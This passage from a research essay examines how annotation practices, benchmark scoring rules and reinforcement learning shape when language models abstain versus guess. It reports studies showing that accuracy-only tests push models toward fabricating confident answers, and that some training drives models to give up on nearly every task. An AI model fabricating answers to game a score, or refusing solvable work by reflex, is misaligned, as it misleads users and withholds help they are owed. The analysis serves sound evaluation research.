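The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. Suppose a theme contains five prompts, ranging from harmless to plainly dangerous. A careful rater who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 may have a ratio near 1, while one who scores them all 80 has a ratio of zero. The filter would keep the second rater. This might partly explain why the "consistent" half gave scores 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign that inconsistent raters are too permissive.

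### Objections to checking raters

In response to objections, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the four types of inconsistency need different treatments, and that better statistical models of noise aren't enough because they can't recover a preference that never existed. They add that averaging many ratings cancels out random errors but doesn't help if a particular wording pushes most raters in the same direction.

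Carelessness is a simpler explanation for inconsistent ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the inconsistencies also occur among people who pass attention checks, and that they depend on content and wording. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all of them, but it could still explain individual cases, such as a rating of 10 for a polite greeting, which may be a slip of the mouse.

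They say checks need not be expensive, because repeating a few items is enough to be useful. In their example, 10,000 ratings cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. They also argue that human ratings will still matter as developers rely more on answers that a computer can check, because safety training and evaluation still depend on human judgement. They accept that nobody yet knows how common these problems are across training sets, or whether filtering produces a better grading model.

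### When a writer has no option to skip

Suppose a writer has to write a demonstration answer to "When did the Port Ellery lighthouse open?" (an invented place). The writer doesn't know, and the form doesn't accept a blank answer. Looking it up might take ten minutes, so the writer enters "The Port Ellery lighthouse opened in 1872." The finished demonstration doesn't show that the date was a guess.

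If the model doesn't know the date, it learns to state one anyway. A truthful writer who knows more than the model would teach it the same habit, but here the date is also false. If the model does know the date, the demonstration trains it to contradict what it knows. A reviewer who knows nothing about the lighthouse and has to choose between "1872" and "I don't know" may well prefer "1872" because it looks complete, and the grading model then learns to reward that kind of reply.

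In the earlier example, the writer knows 700 of 1,000 answers and the model knows 600, and what one knows is independent of what the other knows. If the writer looks up 150 of the 300 answers they don't know and invents the other 150, about 90 of the invented answers will contradict something the model knows, and about 60 will teach it to make up an answer it doesn't know.

A skip option would have let the writer pass over all 300 unfamiliar questions. But the developer shouldn't turn those skips into "I don't know" demonstrations, because the model may know the answers. The form therefore needs an "I can't answer this" control for the writer's own limits and a separate one, "The assistant should say that it can't answer this", for marking the right reply.

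### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Skip option | Questions that writers realise they can't answer | Mistakes by writers who think they know |
| Recorded reasons | Skips that need different follow-up | Reasons chosen to save effort |
| Source checks | Invented and mistaken answers | True answers that the model doesn't know |
| Repeated items | People whose answers keep changing | Errors that people repeat |

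Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, tracking how often people use it, and not penalising them for it. The last point matters because, as the Mechanical Turk result suggests, workers used to quality checks may withhold answers they know. Skipping is also more tempting for people who write examples than it was for those who labelled tweets, because it saves writers several minutes rather than one click. People who rate examples could give a confidence score instead. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), labellers chose a label, explained it and rated their certainty from 1 to 6, so a researcher could later decide which labels were too doubtful to use.

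When writers record why they skipped a question, the developer can decide what to do with it. If the writer lacks the knowledge, another writer can try, and the developer can test the model on the question. If the text is unreadable, the developer should remove it. Unclear, unanswerable and harmful questions each need their own kind of demonstration.

Some recent projects use similar distinctions in practice but don't compare labellers with and without them. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) includes interview questions that distinguish between items that are ambiguous, subjective, or missing the information needed for a label. In *PolERo* (2026), a study of evasive political answers in Romanian, labellers could tag problems by type, and an expert then decided the hard cases or removed them.

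Asking people why they skipped an example can also discourage them from skipping when they don't know the answer. Survey respondents sometimes learn to answer "no" when "yes" leads to more questions. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) found that people corrected fewer suggested labels when they had to supply the right value for each error they reported. A short list of reasons that takes one click is therefore less likely to discourage honest skips than a required text box.

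**Source checks.** A writer can attach the passage that supports an answer, and a second person can confirm that it does. This would catch the date of 1872 even if the writer believed it. Developers could plant false citations to test whether the second person is reading the sources. *PolERo* planted 60 false summaries to see whether labellers were reading the original texts, and the labellers caught 58. Developers would still need to test the model, because it may not know an answer that a source confirms.

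To check whether people answer consistently, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and using at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to identify someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions, who would match their earlier answers about 10 times in 20, but not to rank careful people. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), one labeller gave all ten hidden repeats the same labels as before, but someone who is consistent only 80% of the time would do that about one time in nine. Repeats are less useful for written answers, because a writer may remember an invented date or infer the same wrong answer from the question again.

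Developers can test the form before using it widely. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, recommend a pilot with a few labellers, a random order of items and a record of how long each item takes. A larger trial could use a split ballot, in which a random half of the writers get a skip option, and check everyone's answers against sources. If 30 of 200 answers were invented without the option and 10 of 200 with it, the difference would be 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about three points. The trial would need many writers, because one person who often invents answers could otherwise account for most of the difference.

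## Scores, payments and rewards for abstaining

Any scoring rule that assigns points to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions determines how sure someone should be before answering. Examiners, survey researchers and AI developers have used such rules to change how often people or models guess.

### How a penalty sets the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the chosen confidence threshold. Someone whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score

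p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive if p is greater than t and negative if p is smaller, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A person who is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so they should abstain. A person who is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so they should answer.

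Working backwards, a penalty of L points implies a threshold of L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Counting right answers only |
| 1/3 | 25% | Exam with four options per question |
| 1 | 50% | Artificial Analysis' net score |
| 3 | 75% | |
| 9 | 90% | |

Kalai and colleagues point out that partial credit for abstaining creates the same incentives. If a wrong answer earns nothing and "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a person should again answer only when more than 75% sure.

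The exam's penalty of a third of a point for a wrong answer makes a blind guess among four options worth zero on average, since 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0. Candidates who can rule out even one option should still guess, because they would gain a ninth of a point on average.

Cautious candidates therefore still lose marks. In an earlier example, two people each knew 12 of 20 answers and could rule out two of the four options on the other eight. The one who guesses can expect four more right answers and four wrong ones, for a score of 12 + 4 − 4/3 = 14.7, while the one who abstains scores 12. Without a penalty the scores would be 16 and 12, so the penalty narrows the gap by only a third. A penalty of a full point would close the gap, but guessing would then lower the expected score of anyone who could rule out only one option.

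### Paying people to say "don't know"

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2013), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues used money instead of points to find out whether Democrats and Republicans really believe different facts or just give answers that flatter their own party.

A Democrat who has no idea what happened to unemployment under George W. Bush may enjoy saying that it rose. A payment of any size for right answers gives her no reason to say anything else, because every other answer seems just as likely to be right. She has a reason to stop guessing only if "don't know" also earns something.

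In the first experiment, 419 Democrats and Republicans answered factual questions in a 2008 online survey that had no don't-know option. For each right answer, a random half earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. The researchers valued this incentive at about 17 cents per answer, and it reduced the gap between the parties' answers by 55%.

The second experiment, in 2012, used 795 workers on Mechanical Turk. They answered by moving a slider that covered a fifth of a scale, and an answer was right if the slider overlapped the true value. One group received a flat fee. Another received between 10 cents and $1 for each right answer. A third group was paid the same way as the second, but could also choose "don't know" for 20%, 25% or 33% of the payment for a right answer.

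| Payment | Gap between the parties, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|
| Flat fee | 14.5% |
| For right answers | 5.8% |
| For right answers and "don't know" | 2.8% |

In the third group, 47.8% of responses were "don't know". When that response paid a fifth as much as a right answer, answering paid more on average only if the chance of being right was above 20%, which is roughly the chance of success from placing the slider blindly. Yet 46% of responses at that rate were "don't know". Bullock and colleagues infer that these people thought nearly every position on the scale equally likely. Some may instead have preferred a small certain payment to a gamble. Brown and Pope later found that workers on this platform hide some of what they know.

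Bullock and colleagues conclude that half of the gap remaining after payments for right answers came from people who knew that they didn't know. But they placed every "don't know" at the same point on the scale for both parties, so each one narrows the gap. If both parties abstained equally often, the people who still answered differed by about 2.8/0.522 = 5.4% of the scale, almost as much as when only right answers were paid. Paying for "don't know" seems to have removed some partisan guesses without making the remaining answers less partisan.

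No group had an unpaid don't-know option, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the option. Shen and colleagues later found a smaller partisan gap with an unpaid option, though they changed other parts of the questionnaire too.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

A test that counts only right answers puts a language model in the same position as the uninformed Democrat. OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination argues that such tests help explain why models keep fabricating:

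1. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention.
2. Even a poor guess has some chance of being right.
3. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.
4. Developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and models.
5. They therefore tend to select models that guess.

The third step follows from the first two. In the 2026 version of the argument, Kalai and colleagues prove that it holds whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. To check the first step, they reviewed ten widely used tests and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for abstaining. WildBench grades replies out of 10. Its guidelines give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations, so a made-up answer could still score higher than "I don't know".

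The last two steps are about how developers behave. Kalai and colleagues illustrated them with a simple way of reducing errors. They asked four models each of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA twice and had each model check whether its two answers agreed. They counted disagreements as abstentions.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Score with a 1-point penalty | Same score with the check |
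|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

For all four models, a developer would reject the check if they looked only at accuracy but adopt it if they penalised errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. When the prompt described scoring equivalent to a one-point penalty, Grok 4's score without the check rose from 0.02 to 0.22. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score, even when errors carried no penalty. The no-penalty result is less impressive because the researchers replaced the check in that case with one that picked the better of the two answers and never abstained. Under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero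 without the check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

Open rubrics can also reveal whether a model's abstentions hide knowledge. In Kalai and colleagues' own run of SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini behaved as follows.

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Abstentions fell by about 62 points, but right answers rose by only 6. If the model's other answers stayed much the same, about one in eleven of the new guesses was right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave before. GPT-5-mini had therefore been declining mostly questions it would have got wrong.

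### Objections to the argument

Abbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*, objects that OpenAI confuses producing fluent language with producing valid statements. That may be a fair criticism of how OpenAI explains errors from pretraining, but it doesn't affect the argument about scores, because a test that gives no points for "I don't know" favours guessing regardless of how the model came to guess.

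The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that the idea is old, and that the new part is the claim that changes to training and evaluation could fix the problem. Kalai and colleagues themselves credit Chow's 1970 work for the idea of penalising errors. Language models make it possible for a tester to state the penalty in words and see whether the model adjusts.

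A more serious difficulty is that developers have reduced guessing even though most tests reward it. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* agrees that training rewards guesses, but says companies then use further training to reduce fabrication to a level they consider acceptable. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini. Accuracy scores may slow such progress, but they don't prevent it, and the experiment with the consistency check doesn't measure how much the scores influence developers' decisions.

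Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be. A model that follows a stated penalty for wrong answers may still misjudge the stakes when someone asks about a drug dose without stating a penalty. A scheme with only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions also has no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1904".

### Leading models on a test that penalises errors

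Claude Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, but also more wrong ones (about 22%, compared with just under 5%). The same answers can be rescored with a penalty other than one point for each wrong answer.

| Penalty | Threshold | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 45 |

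The two models would tie at a penalty of roughly half a point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 35%. Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who would accept answers less certain than that, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better for anyone stricter. The models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more when the prompt stated a penalty of 3, and these two might as well.

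Claude Opus 5.5 has the second-highest net score, 48. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis reports. But its net score is not among the top three, so it must get fewer than half the questions right. It therefore gives wrong answers to at most 4% of all questions, but fails to give a full answer to about half of them.

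The choice of measure also affected the ranking when the test was new. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Grok 4 first for accuracy, while Anthropic led on the net score because its models fabricated less.

### Why demonstrations alone set no threshold

A developer can choose a penalty for a test, but supervised fine-tuning has no equivalent setting. For each demonstration, training reduces

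−log P(demonstrated reply)

If the demonstration answers "Punta Gorda", this error depends only on how likely the model was to give that reply. The error is the same whether the model would otherwise have said "Belmopan" or "I don't know". The calculation does not penalize a wrong answer three times as much as it rewards a right one.

Developers express a preference about when the model should abstain by choosing the labelling cut-off. A cut-off of 0.75, for example, puts "I don't know" on questions that the model gets right less than 75% of the time. But the cut-off controls only the labels, and how often the model abstains on new questions depends on what it learns from them. Zhang and colleagues, who compared abstention methods at equal coverage, trained three models with R-Tuning, the method that adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to answers. Coverage ranged from 15% to 74% across three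 sets of factual questions. Some of that variation reflects how hard the questions were, but the developer could not adjust coverage without relabelling the data and retraining the model.

Adding abstentions to the pretraining text would not solve the problem either. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model whose probabilities match its training text will still make up answers about facts that appear too rarely in that text. In their example, if a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors and many abstentions.

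### Rewarding abstention in training

Reinforcement learning, unlike fine-tuning on demonstrations, can use a scoring rule directly. If only right answers earn a reward, training encourages guessing. This may be why AbstentionBench found that reasoning models abstained less. Abstain-R1's rewards likewise encouraged guessing on any question that had an answer.

TruthRL, a method from 2026, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A model trained this way should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions in which an abstention earned 0.5 or −0.5. If p is the probability that an answer is right and a is the reward for abstaining, answering is better when p − (1 − p) > a, so the threshold for p is (1 + a)/2. The threshold should therefore have been 75% with a reward of 0.5, 50% with 0 and 25% with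 −0.5, and the three versions should have answered very different shares of the questions.

| Model and test | Coverage at a threshold of 75% | At 50% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 73% | 73% | 74% |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 77% | 78% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 46% | 43% | 38% |

In eight of the nine combinations of model and test, coverage varied by less than five points. In the ninth, shown in the last row, Llama answered more questions when the reward for abstaining was higher. So a reward can set an exact threshold without producing a model that follows it.

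Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, offer an explanation for the most extreme form of this problem. They study "fallbacks", which include abstaining and any other safe way of giving up. A success earns 1, a fallback earns c and an error earns 0, so c is the threshold. If S, F and E are the probabilities of success, fallback and error, ordinary training tries to maximise

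S + cF

Early in training, a model may succeed so rarely that giving up earns more on average than trying. It soon learns to give up almost every time, and training can no longer correct it because it produces almost no successes to learn from. In a maze task, two standard training methods led models to take the fallback every time within a few steps when c was 0.4. With one of these methods, the same happened at every value tested from 0.3 upwards, but models nearly stopped using the fallback when c was 0.1.

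Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − c) log S + c log(1 − E)

The logarithm of S drops steeply as success becomes rare, so training keeps pushing the model to solve the task. Suppose c is 0.4 and a model gives up 98% of the time, succeeds 1% and fails 1%. In a simple calculation with only these three outcomes, this push is about 100 times stronger than under ordinary training.

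The new formula also softens the threshold. Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability q whenever it tries, and training affects only how often it tries. Under ordinary scoring, it should never try if q is below c. Under GracefulRL, the best share of attempts is

(1 − c)/(1 − q)

or every time if q is at least c. With c = 0.75, a model with an 80% chance of success should always answer, as before. But with a 60% chance it should still answer 0.25/0.4 = 62.5% of the time, although the original rule says to abstain. The method avoids collapse partly by tolerating some answers that are not worth the risk.

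Arora and colleagues tested it on small Qwen3 models that solved mathematics problems. They trained each model with five values of c at once, and ended each problem with an instruction matching the value, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On problems from the AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, the 4-billion-parameter model got 79.1% wrong when told to always attempt an answer. When it was told to avoid guessing, errors fell to 8.9% and right answers fell by only 3.1 points.

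By these figures, the cautious model solved at most 18% of the problems and abstained on nearly three quarters. At best, about two thirds of its answers were right, far more than a fifth but less than the 80% that a strict threshold of 0.8 would require. The instructions also affected how the model handled questions outside mathematics. Its score on AbstentionBench rose from 0.47 at c = 0.2 to 0.68 at c = 0.8. This score combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declined with the share of its abstentions that were warranted.

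Rewarding fallbacks can even increase success. In the game Minesweeper, where uncovering a mine ends the game, Arora and colleagues counted a game as a fallback if the model hit no mine but ran out of turns. With c = 0.5, the model won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. When only winning earned a reward, the model won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. The model without a reward for fallbacks took more risks near the end of a game, when a cautious move could no longer earn a reward. Arora and colleagues suggest that caution kept the other model in positions where it could still win.

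### Controlling abstention from outside the model

Zhang and colleagues do not train the model to abstain. Their method, TAPS, first uses reinforcement learning to make the model as accurate as possible, scoring a right answer 1 and anything else, including an abstention, −1. A separate program then estimates how likely each answer is to be right and withholds those below a threshold. A developer can change the threshold without retraining the model.

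They developed TAPS after analysing why training a model to abstain reduces errors. Let C be coverage and W the share of all questions that the model got wrong before training. Let A be the net number of errors that training corrected, as a share of the answered questions, and D the share of withheld questions that the model originally got wrong. Then

error rate among answers = W/C − A − D × (1 − C)/C

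Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it answers 60 and declines 40, including 35 it had got wrong before. That leaves 15 errors among the 60 questions it answers. Training corrects a net 6 of these, so 9 of the 60 answers are wrong, an error rate of 0.15. The formula gives the same rate: 0.833 − 0.1 − 0.583 = 0.15.

On average, about 84% of the questions that TruthRL's models declined to answer were ones the original models had got wrong. A filter that sampled several answers and measured how much their meanings differed did equally well with the original models, at about 85%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, not better abstention. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined a more accurate model with a filter, in this case a probe of the model's internal signals. The table gives average error rates among answered questions, and each row compares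 methods at the same coverage.

| Abstention training | Trained to abstain | Original model with a filter | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, using demonstrations | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, using rewards | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO, using rewards that adapt during training | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The first row matters most to people who write demonstrations. R-Tuning's models made more errors than the original models did with a filter, so on this measure the demonstrations were worse than no abstention training.

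TAPS's advantage over TruthRL is much less secure. Across the three versions of TruthRL, TAPS's error rate was 1.5 points lower on average, and it won 17 of 27 comparisons. But the whole advantage came from Qwen3 8B, the only reasoning model, where it was about 5 points. On the other two models, TAPS did slightly worse.

Arora and colleagues also compared their method, GracefulRL, with a filter. For the filter, they trained a model to state its confidence alongside each answer, then withheld answers whose stated confidence fell below a threshold. GracefulRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. This doesn't contradict the results for TAPS, because Arora and colleagues used mathematics problems and the model's stated confidence, while Zhang and colleagues used factual questions and other measures of confidence. Neither team tested its method against the other's.

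A filter depends on how well it recognises errors. The probes that Cheang and colleagues tested were much worse at detecting confident errors, such as naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, so raising the threshold would remove many right answers before it removed those errors. A filter also can't explain what information is missing or ask which Edith Marlow the user means. An assistant would still have to learn such replies, perhaps from demonstrations of what to say when the filter withholds an answer. And a filter that judges a finished answer acts too late if an agent has already cancelled a flight or uncovered a mine.
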